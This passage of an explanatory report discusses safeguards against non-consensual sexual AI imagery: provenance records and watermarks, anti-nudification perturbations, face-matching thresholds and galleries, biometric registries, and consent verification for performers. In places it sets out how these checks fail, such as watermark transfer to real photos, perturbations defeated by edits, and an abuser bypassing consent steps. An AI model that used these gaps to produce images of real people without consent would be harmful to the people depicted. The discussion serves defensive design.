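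A service cannot reliably recognise AI-generated pictures by their appearance. In one test by Leng and colleagues, a detector identified only 48% of Janus's pictures as fake. A retrained detector exceeded 90% accuracy across all the models, but fell from 93% to 80% on one of them when the prompts became more detailed. A service that relied on such a detector would reject many pictures of invented characters. It might also accept edited photographs of real people, because these are partly AI-generated too.

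Marks that the generator adds are better evidence. One type is a signed record under C2PA, an industry standard. When the generator makes a picture, it attaches a record of facts, such as which tool made the picture and which other pictures went into it, and signs the record with a secret key. At upload, a program uses the company's public certificate to check the signature, and checks that the record matches the picture. The check fails if someone has changed the record or the picture without the key.

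An image's provenance record often gets lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove it. OpenAI therefore also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that changes the pixels themselves. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but holds less information than the record. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a watermark containing a short code that a program uses to find the lost record in a database.

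OpenAI's public checking tool draws no conclusion about a picture without a mark, because the picture may have lost its marks. An adult generator can be stricter and reject the picture. An honest user then has to find the original file or generate the character again, which is inconvenient but harms nobody.

Forgery is more serious, because a watermark transferred to a real woman's photograph could make the photograph look like the system's own work. One defence is a visual fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes what the original picture shows. The service stores it with the record and compares it with the fingerprint of the uploaded picture. Awan and Collomosse simulated 2,000 such transfers. A general-purpose fingerprint rejected only 20.9% of them, while one trained to detect copies rejected them all. Both still accepted original pictures after compression, slight cropping or similar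 changes. However, the test paired photographs at random, so a service would also need results for pictures that look alike.

Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that the person shown is invented. If the company's ordinary mode lets users edit family photographs, the edited pictures will have the company's mark too. The adult mode should therefore accept only pictures whose records show they were made without uploaded photographs. SynthID alone is not enough, since more than one company uses it and it does not show who is in a picture.

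A simpler solution for most services is to store the pictures each user generates, with a note of what went into them, and let the user choose one to edit. The server then works from its own copy, so there is no upload to check and no mark to forge. Signed records and watermarks are useful mainly for pictures the service no longer stores.

### Changes people can make to their own photographs

People who worry about nudification can run their photographs through a program before posting them. The program makes changes to the pixels that are too small for a viewer to notice but are designed to disrupt a generator if it is later used to edit the picture.

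*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods against nudification, using AI-generated pictures of 648 clothed adults so that no real person would be harmed. It scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores when its detectors found less nudity and exposed skin in the result. AdvPaint scored 0.951 when the edit covered exactly the area it had assumed, compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures. But people who post photographs can't know which area a stranger will edit, and when the edited area differed from the one AdvPaint had assumed, its score fell to between 0.739 and 0.283, depending on the size of the difference.

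The other methods did worse. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored 0.328 and 0.420 even when the assumed area was right, which is lower than the score with no protection. These scores may be somewhat too low, because they depend partly on NudeNet, which gives false alarms. Three of the four methods also made the person much less recognisable to a face-recognition program, but it isn't clear that the person's friends would be confused too. Qiwei and colleagues argue that a defence that leaves the body sexualised is not good enough.

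Other researchers have tried to stop generators from copying a face into a new picture. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called IDGuardian, which takes about 47 seconds per photograph. On one generator, it reduced the average similarity between the generated face and the real one from 0.582 to 0.126, but ordinary image compression raised it to 0.340. On another generator, the similarity fell only from 0.675 to 0.444. For commercial services, Xiong and colleagues report only "a certain degree of defense".

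None of these methods can protect a picture that is already online, because any copies people saved before the protection was added remain unprotected. Friends, schools and employers also post photographs, often without asking the people in them. A photograph protected today also has to withstand future generators, and its owner cannot update the copies that other people have.

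## Matching faces against real people

A picture can pass the checks on the prompt and on any uploaded photograph and still show a real person. The user may have described someone without naming her, or the model may have produced a lookalike by accident. A service can look for these cases by comparing the face in the finished picture with stored photographs of real people. This works well when the list of people is short and the likeness is close, but a generator's maker often has to deal with a long list and looser likenesses.

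### From a picture to a match

A face-matching program first finds the face in a picture, crops it, and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns the crop into a face embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that represents the face. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes one way to train the network. Engineers give it three photographs at a time, the first two of one person and the third of somebody else, and adjust it until the first embedding is closer to the second than to the third by a set margin.

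Next, the program measures how alike two embeddings are. If a and b are embeddings scaled to length 1, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

The score s runs from −1 to 1, and the program reports a match if s reaches a threshold. Some programs instead use the distance d between the embeddings, which gives the same information because d² = 2 − 2s.

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, measured similarity scores with ArcFace, a widely used program. Two photos of the same person scored 0.71 on average, while photos of different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. Few ordinary pairs score near 0.4, so a threshold there separates the two groups well.

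The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of two different people that the program wrongly labels as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly labels as different people. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

Comparing one face with one claimed person is the easier task. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by face, and a service could do the same to check that a consenting user is the person in a photograph. NIST normally sets the threshold for this task so that one in a million comparisons between different people gives a false match. At that setting, a program from Iris ID that ranked 112th still matched about 99% of same-person pairs in border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses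 with updated algorithm*.

The harder task is to compare one face with everyone in a gallery, the set of stored embeddings. Each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. Police run such searches hoping to find the person, but a generator's maker expects most searches to find nobody because most of the faces it checks are invented.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

Suppose the false match rate is f and the gallery holds N people. An invented face avoids matching any one of them with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids matching all of them with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance that it matches at least one is:

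1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

At a false match rate of one in a million, the chance that an invented face matches at least one real person is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 people, 10% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. If the gallery held all eight billion people, an invented face would match about 8,000 of them on average.

The figure of 8,000 is N × f, which holds whether or not the comparisons are independent. The percentages assume independence, which fails for real faces because some are of a common type and others are unusual. Suppose half of a generator's faces have a false match rate of two in a million and the other half never match anyone. The average is still one in a million, but the share of faces that match someone in a gallery of a million falls from 63% to 43%. The common half would match someone 86% of the time, so users who like ordinary-looking characters would usually trigger the filter.

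Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, note that accuracy depends most directly on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. Adding men to a gallery makes little difference to a search for a woman. An adult generator that mostly draws young women, and compares them with a gallery of actresses and models, will therefore get more false matches than a vendor's general figure suggests. If a vendor measured its false match rate on random pairs, half of which were a man and a woman, the rate between women could be about twice as high. False matches are even more likely between relatives, and identical twins may be impossible to tell apart.

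Engineers who search large galleries use a much stricter threshold than the one behind these percentages. NIST (2021) counts false alarms per search rather than per comparison, so its false positive rate depends on the size of the gallery as well as the threshold. In one earlier round of its tests, NIST limited false alarms to 0.3% of searches. ID Tech Wire reports that a program from Idemia then missed 0.16% of the people it should have found among 1.6 million mugshots. If the comparisons were independent, the 0.3% limit would correspond to a false match rate of about two in a billion per comparison.

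Searches of even larger galleries now work well. Kim and colleagues report that the best systems in NIST's tests miss 0.13% of people in a gallery of 12.4 million. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest program had come first in most of NIST's gallery tests, including one with 12 million people. The company said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since 2025, but did not give the error rates.

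A generator's maker can't expect face matching to perform as well as it does in NIST's tests, which use official photographs of real people, most of them facing the camera. A generated picture may show its subject from the side, in poor light or with an exaggerated expression, and may only roughly resemble a real person.

### When nearly every invented face matches

Researchers have made large collections of synthetic faces to train face recognition programs without using photographs of real people. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine of these collections reproduced real people from the generators' training data. They compared each synthetic face with its closest match in several collections of real photographs, using a match threshold set at a false match rate of 0.1%.

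At least 99.9% of the synthetic faces matched someone in each of two of the real collections, CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, even when the generator had never used that collection. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call such matches "phantom leakage".

The gallery formula explains the result. CASIA-WebFace contains photographs of 10,572 people, so at a false match rate of 0.1%, an unrelated face should match about 11 of them. The chance that it matches nobody is about one in 40,000. Real people would fail the same test, because the closest lookalikes in CASIA-WebFace also score above the threshold. These lookalikes are more similar to each other than the synthetic faces are to them.

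The formula gives the wrong answer for a third collection, CelebA, which has about 10,000 celebrities. It again predicts that nearly every synthetic face will match someone, but one recognition program matched 0.3% of the faces in the synthetic collection HyperFace and another matched 97.4%. Using the average of five programs' scores matched 8.8%. The researchers had set each program's threshold on a different collection of photographs, and the false match rate evidently did not hold here. A company should measure false matches on its own generated faces and its own gallery before it relies on a vendor's figure.

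An earlier study, *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024), ran into the same problem with a threshold ten times stricter. It found that almost every face in six synthetic collections matched someone in the generator's training data. The researchers examined the closest pairs by eye. Some were convincing copies of real people, but others merely looked similar or showed children, whose faces recognition programs often confuse. Copies remained in one collection, DCFace, even though its makers had already deleted faces that scored too close to the training data.

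### Telling real leakage from resemblance

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure called Scaled Overlap, which uses the resemblance between real strangers as its standard. For each synthetic face, they find the similarity to its closest real face, S. For each real face, they find the similarity to the closest face of a different real person, R. Ignoring ties, the measure is:

Scaled Overlap = 100 × P(S > R)

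This is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen S is larger than a randomly chosen R. A value of 50 means synthetic faces are about as close to real people as real strangers are to each other. A value well above 50 means the generator is reproducing people. The researchers average the similarity scores of five programs to reduce the effect of any one program's mistakes.

They calculated the measure for single pictures and for invented characters, each represented by the average embedding of its pictures. Of the 36 pairings of a synthetic and a real collection, only three scored above 50 for characters: IDNet at 57, SFace2 at 69 and CemiFace at 93. In all three cases, the makers had used the real collection to train or steer the generator.

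CemiFace is an example of real leakage. Five of the 55 pictures of each character were copies of real photographs. After the researchers removed them, single pictures scored 49, about what one would expect of strangers, but characters still scored 89. The average of a character's pictures was unusually close to a real person, even though each picture looked like a new person. The strongest leakage came from the real faces used to steer the generator, not from its training data.

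If an adult service lets users keep an invented character and make new pictures of her, checking each picture separately might miss a resemblance to a real person that the average of 50 pictures would reveal. The service could store an average embedding for each character and check that as well. It should also avoid using real people's embeddings as starting points for new characters.

Scaled Overlap describes a whole collection of pictures, so it can't show whether a particular one should be blocked. It also requires access to the training data, which many generator makers don't disclose. *FaceKit* (2026), which describes software for studying faces in rare diseases, uses a related method that is easier to adapt. It measures the distance from each real face outside the training data to the nearest face inside it, then sets a threshold that only the closest 1%, say, fall below. If far more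 than 1% of generated faces fall below that threshold, the generator is probably copying.

A service could set the threshold for its own gallery in the same way. It would recruit volunteers who are not in the gallery, measure how closely each resembles their nearest match in it, and set the threshold according to the share of volunteers it is willing to block. This accounts for the gallery's size and for lookalikes without assuming independence. The volunteers would need to resemble the people the generator draws, and the service would have to repeat the measurement as the gallery grew.

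### When a real likeness fails to match

A strict threshold causes the opposite error. In early 2026, internet users asked Grok to remove the mask of a US immigration agent who had shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. An image search on the result led them to the wrong man, a newspaper publisher. Cooper and Farid then tested how well AI tools reconstruct a hidden face. They had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

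With the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million, two recognition programs missed 45% and 52% of the reconstructed faces, but at most 0.005% of ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person. The table lists the miss rates for reconstructed faces alongside the chance of a false match, calculated with the gallery formula.

| False match rate per comparison | Reconstructed faces missed | Invented faces matching someone among 1,000 people | Among 10,000 | Among 1 million |
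|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14–17% | 63% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23–29% | 10% | 63% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 100,000 | 34–41% | 1% | 10% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 1 million | 45–52% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A search of millions of faces needs a much stricter threshold, with about two false matches per billion comparisons. A rough extrapolation from Cooper and Farid's averages suggests that the programs would then miss around four in five reconstructed faces, while still recognising more than 99% of ordinary pairs. A company that copies a border agency's settings could therefore get excellent test results on real photographs but poor ones on the pictures it generates.

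The scores also vary from one attempt to the next. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT reconstruct one senator's face 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The average, 0.42, is almost exactly the one-in-a-million threshold, so a filter set at that threshold would have blocked about half of the pictures and passed the rest.

This is only indirect evidence about generators. The tools had to guess the part of the face behind the mask, while a user who uploads a clear photograph supplies the whole face. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, faces copied from unprotected photographs scored closer to an ordinary pair than these reconstructions did, though the two scales may differ. A face made from a written description could well score lower than a reconstruction. Cooper and Farid also estimated the strictest thresholds by fitting a bell curve to the scores of 400 faces,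 too few to observe a one-in-a-million lookalike.

A low face-matching score does not mean that nobody would recognise the person. Colleagues who have seen her from many angles for years, and who know her hair and clothes, may recognise her in a picture that a program fails to match to her. The law protects people whom others can identify, so recognition by people who know her is the better test of whether the safeguard has failed.

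### Who should be in the gallery

Celebrities are the obvious people to include in the gallery, because ten thousand of them would cover most of the people a model can draw from its training data, and good photographs of them are easy to find. A false match does little harm, because the service can discard the face and draw another before the user sees it. At a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, it would have to redraw about one invented face in ten. That seems acceptable in exchange for catching more poor likenesses, although a false match would annoy a user whose established character suddenly stopped working.

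Redrawing is also better than asking a moderator to decide, because a lookalike that fools the program often fools people too. Argueta and colleagues showed people photo line-ups that contained the closest wrong match from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. Larger galleries made people more likely to pick the wrong person and more confident in that choice. Argueta and colleagues also cite a study in which professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when they compared a face with the eight closest passport photographs from a gallery of over a million.

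A celebrity gallery can protect only celebrities, and more than half of the people in the 4chan pictures that Cui and colleagues studied were not celebrities. A small gallery could help more if a company has both an ordinary mode and an adult mode. The company could compare each adult picture with faces in photographs the same user has uploaded in the ordinary mode. If a user has uploaded pictures of 20 people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 would block only about 2% of invented faces. The threshold could therefore be loose enough to catch many imperfect likenesses of a classmate or a former partner. This check wouldn't help if the user had uploaded nothing, and it would mean scanning the faces of people who never dealt with the company.

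Private people could also enrol themselves. This would most help people who have already been targeted and want to stop it from happening again. Most people won't enrol before anything has happened to them, and many will never hear of the option.

Enrolment has the advantage that a person can supply several photographs. If the face being checked is really hers, several of her photographs should rank near the top of the matches, whereas a stranger's face may resemble only one of them. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses this pattern to judge whether a person is in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that, in tests on mugshots, agreement among a person's photographs predicted enrolment more accurately than a threshold on the match score. Neither paper tested generated faces, which may resemble a real person too weakly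 for her photographs to agree.

Putting everyone in the gallery would protect the most people, but so many generated faces would falsely match someone that the service could hardly draw anyone. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% with eight billion people, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 800 billion. Twins and other close relatives make that unrealistic. Collecting enough photographs may be possible, since Kim and colleagues cite a report of a database of 50 billion faces. But few companies are less suited to hold a searchable record of everyone's face than one that sells sexual images.

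### Registries and likeness detection

A shared registry could let people enrol without giving every generator company their face. Awan and Collomosse built a prototype that answers a query about a picture without revealing the stored embedding. Keeping the embedding secret matters because people can't change their face as they would a leaked password, and someone who obtained the embedding could use it to track the person across other services.

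Suppose the registry holds a woman's embedding q. A company computes the embedding v of a new picture and sends it to the registry. The registry then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that lets the company confirm a statement about hidden numbers without learning them. The statement is:

(q₁ − v₁)² + (q₂ − v₂)² + … + (q₅₁₂ − v₅₁₂)² ≤ R²

R is the largest distance that counts as a match. If the proof is valid, the company knows that the picture matches the registered face, and it can refuse the picture or look up the terms on which the registered person allows use of her likeness.

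On a laptop, the registry's side took about 6.7 seconds to produce a proof for one registered person, and the company's side took about 0.32 seconds to check it. Producing a separate proof for each of 10,000 people would take more than 18 hours on that laptop. A practical registry would probably run an ordinary search first and prove only the matches. The company would then have to trust the registry when it reported no match. The registry would also need usable copies of the embeddings for its search, so a break-in there could still expose them.

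Awan and Collomosse demonstrated the cryptography, but their face matching needs more work. They set each recognition program's threshold so that it wrongly matched different people as often as it failed to match the same person. These equal error rates ranged from 1.2% to 10.2%. Even at 1.2%, about 70% of unrelated faces would match someone in a registry of 100 people. They skipped the usual step of aligning the eyes and mouth, which may explain some of the errors. A stricter threshold would barely change the computation needed for the proof.

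Repeated queries are another risk. Awan and Collomosse warn that someone who can ask unlimited questions may gradually narrow down a hidden value, although this is less practical for an embedding with hundreds of numbers. More simply, anyone with a photograph of a woman could ask whether she had registered. A registry should therefore accept queries only from approved companies and limit how many each can send.

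YouTube already runs a large likeness-detection scheme, though it searches published videos, not images straight from a generator. The company began developing it in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, and extended it to politicians and journalists in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Participants in that pilot had to supply a government ID and a video selfie. Android Authority reports that YouTube has since opened the scheme to adult users generally, with almost no requirements for who counts as a "creator".

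When YouTube's software finds a possible match, the enrolled person reviews the video and can ask for its removal, though YouTube doesn't always agree because it allows parody and satire. This review largely prevents false matches from causing removals, since people know whether a video shows them. An adult generator can't sensibly do the same, because it would have to send people sexual pictures that may show them and keep its users waiting for an answer. It has to rely on the similarity score alone. The resulting mistakes are tolerable because the service can replace an invented face that it wrongly rejects.

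### The objection from biometric privacy

Face matching may itself break the law. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros et al., 2025) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act treat facial data as protected biometric data. The Illinois act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue if it doesn't. People who enrol can give that consent, but a celebrity whose embedding a company computed from press photographs has not. Neither has a woman whom a user depicts without her knowledge, yet the company must scan the picture to find out whether she is in the gallery.

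The best reply is that a service can limit the face data it keeps to people who enrol. YouTube's software also detects other people's faces while it searches, but YouTube says it cannot identify them and discards the data immediately, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. A generator company could adopt the same rule and invite celebrities to enrol through their agents. Some celebrities would still be missing from the gallery, but the service could refuse prompts that name them. A court might still treat a brief scan as collection, so a company would need legal advice before scanning faces in ordinary uploads.

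Some critics object even to voluntary enrolment. According to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026), privacy advocates warned that YouTube's scheme could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* (2025) reports a concern that Google could use the faces to train AI. YouTube now asks people to agree to biometric searches when they enrol, and lets them choose separately whether the company may use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models. They can also leave the scheme and ask YouTube to delete their facial data.

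That choice is welcome, but it's still unfair to ask people to give up their biometric data for protection from a product they never wanted. An independent registry allowed to use faces only for matching would be better than a separate gallery at every generator company. Enrolment should remain optional, and a company shouldn't treat a woman's absence from the registry as consent.

The recognition programs also have a consent problem, because engineers trained many of them on photographs taken from the web. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' 2025 review lists 16 prominent collections of real faces, ten of which their creators no longer distribute. The review recommends using synthetic faces instead and reports that programs trained on the best synthetic collections are as accurate as programs trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of real faces. It praises CemiFace, among other public synthetic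 collections, but the same group later found that CemiFace leaked real identities more strongly than the other collections it tested.

### Bodies, voices and tattoos

Face matching does not protect someone who is recognisable only by other features, such as a tattoo. The program may also fail to detect that a picture has no face to compare. Some of the closest matches that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel retrieved were generated pictures with no face. A service should therefore treat an explicit picture without a detectable face as unchecked and rely on information about where the picture came from.

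Voice programs can compare recordings much as face programs compare pictures, and large galleries cause the same problem with false matches. Likeness schemes have been slower to cover voices. YouTube's scheme still covered only faces when it opened to adult users generally, although the company said it was working to add audio in 2026.

Some researchers identify people by body shape or the way they walk as well as by face, but this would help little against nudification, because the generator invents the body. A tattoo that was visible in the original photograph may survive the edit, and software could search for it. But a registry would first need a picture of the tattoo, and a woman with one on her hip may not want to send that picture.

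## Verifying the consent of the person shown

A company that refuses photographs of real people by default can still serve a performer who wants explicit pictures of herself if it can prove that she agreed. Filters and face searches can't prove this, so the company has to get proof from her.

Under the EU's ban, the consent of the person shown must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The regulation does not define these terms, but lawmakers expect companies to collect consent in line with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has much the same conditions. Europe's privacy regulators explain those conditions in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), which put the burden of proving consent on the company. The guidelines concern personal data in general and are six years older than the ban, so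 a court might be stricter about sexual images.

### What could prove each condition

Explicit consent is the easiest to prove. The person has to state that she agrees, which she can do by signed form, email or electronic signature. The Board also describes a two-step process, in which she replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms with a link or a code sent to her phone. A signature shows that somebody agreed, but not that the signer is the person in the photographs.

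Consent is unambiguous if she took a deliberate step that can only mean yes. Silence, a pre-ticked box and accepting a site's general terms don't count. The company can keep a copy of the screen she saw and a log of what she pressed, but it can't show that she read the screen. The Board warns that people who face too many consent requests stop reading them.

For her consent to be informed, the person shown needs to know at least who is asking, for what purpose, which data the company will use, and that she can withdraw. The company can store the exact consent text and test whether volunteers understand it. But she is agreeing to pictures that don't exist yet, so even a clear text may give her the wrong idea of them. Samples showing an invented person would give her a better idea of what the model might generate.

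Specific consent means a separate yes for each purpose, and a new one if the purpose changes. A form that lists kinds of content, with an unticked box beside each, is decent evidence of this. It is less clear how detailed the list has to be, because the EU's ban requires consent to "that generation", which could mean each picture. If the performer writes the prompts herself, each request is evidence that she wanted that picture. If her fans write them, she would have to approve each picture, or the company would have to hope that a court accepts consent to a narrow category such as solo nudity.

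No record can prove that consent was free. Under the Board's guidelines, consent is invalid if any pressure keeps a person from exercising her own will. A woman whose partner is pressuring her from behind the laptop can show her passport, pass a liveness check and tick every box, and her file will look like anyone else's. A company can watch for warning signs, such as several women's files listing the same bank account. It can also ask each woman to enrol alone, pay her directly, and wait a few days before making the first picture. These steps may help a woman whose partner is sometimes out of the house, but they do little for a woman whose partner watches her constantly.

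Employers can apply pressure too. In the Board's view, employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences. A studio that hires a performer only if she hands over a digital replica of herself would struggle to meet that test, even with a signed contract. The Board notes that imbalances of power also arise outside employment, which matters because many performers are contractors. A performer can be paid and still consent freely, but the company has to show that she could have refused. The safest arrangement is for the performer to hold the account herself and license the studio to use it.

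### A procedure from passport to withdrawal

A full procedure would have seven steps:

1. The performer photographs an identity document, and the service checks it.
2. She passes a liveness check.
3. The service compares her live face with the portrait on the document, then with every reference photograph she supplies.
4. She agrees to named kinds of content and decides who may request and see them.
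5. The service compares the face in each finished picture with hers before it releases the picture.
6. It stores a record of what she agreed to, when, and the text she saw.
7. She can withdraw from her account at any time, after which the service stops making pictures of her and deletes her material.

Step 3 compares one face with one other, so it avoids the false matches that accumulate in searches of a large gallery. Taking the reference photographs during the live session would be better than accepting uploads, because a woman of 25 might upload a picture of herself at 16. That picture could match her face well enough to pass, and no consent can make a sexual version of it lawful.

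Step 5 can use a loose threshold because each picture has to match only one person's face. If pictures of the performer match as poorly as the reconstructed faces that Cooper and Farid tested, the service would have to redraw about one in six of them at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

Suppose two people sign up on the same day. Nadine is a performer. Peter has kept 40 photographs of his former girlfriend, Joanne.

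Nadine completes the first three steps in a few minutes. The service rejects one of her photographs because it also shows a friend. She agrees to solo nudity, leaves the other boxes unchecked and requests ten pictures. The service discards two that don't resemble her and generates replacements.

Peter is an adult with a valid passport, so he passes the first two steps under his own name. Step 3 stops him because his face doesn't match Joanne's photographs. A copy of her passport wouldn't help, since the live face has to match the document too. If he enrols with photographs of himself and then asks for a picture of Joanne, step 5 should reject it. A service that only asked him to confirm that Joanne had agreed would have let him through at the start.

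Peter is harder to stop if Joanne enrolled freely while they were together and he still has access to the account, because the consent on file is real and every picture matches her. A fresh live check at the start of each session would stop him, though it would somewhat annoy Nadine. If he threatens Joanne into enrolling, none of the checks stops him, and she has to rely on withdrawing once she can do so safely.

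The procedure doesn't affect pictures that Peter has already saved, and it covers only one company's service. It also achieves nothing if the same company's ordinary photo editor can be used to undress Joanne in a photo without a consent check. If the courts let Minnesota enforce its nudification act, Nadine's consent would not satisfy it.

### What an uploader's promise is worth

Pornhub's owner, MindGeek (now Aylo), relied for years on uploaders to confirm that everyone in a video had agreed. In 2015, a man published an intimate video of his former girlfriend on the company's sites, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Aylo (formerly MindGeek)'s Compliance with PIPEDA* (2024). She had felt pressured to make the video. Its title and tags included her name and university, and strangers from several countries contacted her on Facebook. MindGeek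 usually disabled a copy within a day of her request, but new ones kept appearing. A takedown service later requested the removal of more than 700 copies from more than 80 websites.

MindGeek began verifying uploaders' identities in 2020 and argued that this would deter abuse. It gave the commissioner no example of having reported an uploader of non-consensual material to the police. Until at least October 2022, banned uploaders could return with a new username and email address.

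The company also audited some uploaders who did not appear in their own videos. About 70% failed to produce the proof of consent they had promised to obtain. Some may have had consent and lost the paperwork, and the audits did not cover every kind of upload. Even so, a promise that most of these uploaders could not back up is poor evidence of consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that in some of these cases, the site showed the video to millions of users and took it down only weeks later, when the audit ended.

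Moderators looked for signs that someone in a video had not consented. Some reviewed 500 or more videos a day, which leaves less than a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. A person can look willing on camera without having agreed to publication, so more time would not have solved the problem. With a generator, moderators would have even less evidence, because the model generates the person's facial expression.

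The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the company get consent directly from each person shown. The company rejected the findings, and in March 2025 the commissioner asked the Federal Court to enforce that requirement. The case was still pending in October 2025, when the court let CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, intervene (CIPPIC, 2025).

### Performer records and card-network rules

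Section 2257 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires American pornography producers to examine each performer's identity document and record their name, date of birth and any other names they have used. Officials may inspect the records at all reasonable times, and a first offence can bring up to five years in prison. The law exists to keep minors out of pornography. It doesn't require proof of consent, so a producer could have perfect records for an adult who was forced to perform.

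Section 2257A, which covers simulated sexual conduct, seems to fit AI generators better than Section 2257. Section 2257 covers computer-manipulated images of "an actual human being", which sounds as if it includes nudification, but it concerns actual sexual conduct, and nobody performs any for a generated picture. It is uncertain how a court would apply either section to a generator, and an American company that serves performers would be wise to keep the records they require anyway.

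Producers and artists challenged both sections in 2009. In 2020 an appeals court upheld them in general but barred the government from applying them to a few plaintiffs, including artists and educators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2021) confirms that the sections remain in force for the commercial industry. They may have had little practical effect, though, since Courthouse News reported in 2020 that the government had not searched any records in years.

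Card networks do ask about consent. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in December 2020, and the next year Mastercard began to require "clear, unambiguous and documented consent" (*Protecting our network, protecting you*). Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), adult sites may accept uploads only from people whose government identification they have verified, and they must review everything before publication. Uploaders must have written consent from everyone shown to being depicted, to publication and, where it applies, to downloading. Anyone shown can appeal, and the site must remove the material if it can't establish that the person consented. If the person says their consent is legally void and the site disagrees, a neutral body decides at the site's expense.

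Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* sets out similar duties and extends the ban on non-consensual material to computer-generated content. According to Feebeck's *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* (2026), Visa's category for adult businesses now expressly includes AI-generated content. To accept cards, the operator of an adult generator must therefore follow the card networks' rules as well as the law.

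Mastercard's appeal process is worth copying, but its consent rule has serious weaknesses. The uploader collects and keeps the forms, much like the arrangement that failed Pornhub's audits. The forms also cover an existing recording, so a performer who signed one has not agreed to a replica that can appear in any scene a customer describes.

Sex workers' groups object that the rules are already too harsh. In *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), the ACLU and several such groups told the US Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's policy substantially harms sex workers with no demonstrable benefit. Visa says that corrective measures and terminations for merchants' rule-breaking rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024, but that figure covers all kinds of business and measures enforcement, so it doesn't address the complaint. A generator could burden performers less, because a single live enrolment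 can cover many pictures.

### Sora and the licensed replica

OpenAI's video app Sora, relaunched in September 2025, sought consent directly from the person shown. Users could record their appearance and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), only users could decide who used their character, and they could revoke access at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other people's drafts. Sora blocked sexual material, but an adult generator with a similar feature would face many of the same problems.

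The consent feature did not stop users from depicting people who had never enrolled. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies announced that they were working together on stronger protections. An adult service has to block real people by default and make exceptions for those who consent.

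9to5Mac reported that once people who had enrolled gave someone permission to use their likeness, they had almost no say over what that person did with it, and could be shown voicing political views they opposed. OpenAI then let them write restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary. The right to see and delete drafts is useful, but another user has already seen the video by then, which can itself be humiliating if the video is sexual.

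By March 2026, OpenAI also accepted photographs of users' family and friends if the user declared that those people had consented. It applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters. This may be a fair compromise for a birthday greeting, but for adult content it would mean relying again on the kind of user promise that Canada's commissioner had rejected. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, so there was little time to see how well the later controls worked.

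Before the closure, OpenAI had planned to make money from the feature. Scientific American suggested that people might license their digital doubles, much as photo libraries license pictures, and set their own terms and prices. An adult performer could do the same, for example by allowing nudity but no sexual acts, only for paying subscribers, and only until the end of next year.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such terms. Software compares each request with the conditions the person has set, and the generator proceeds only if the request meets them. The researchers argue that permission to train on someone's work is all or nothing, because that person can't control how others later use the model, whereas permission checked at each request can depend on the purpose of that request. They developed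 the idea for music. For explicit pictures, the service would also have to check the resulting image, since a model may draw more than the user requested.

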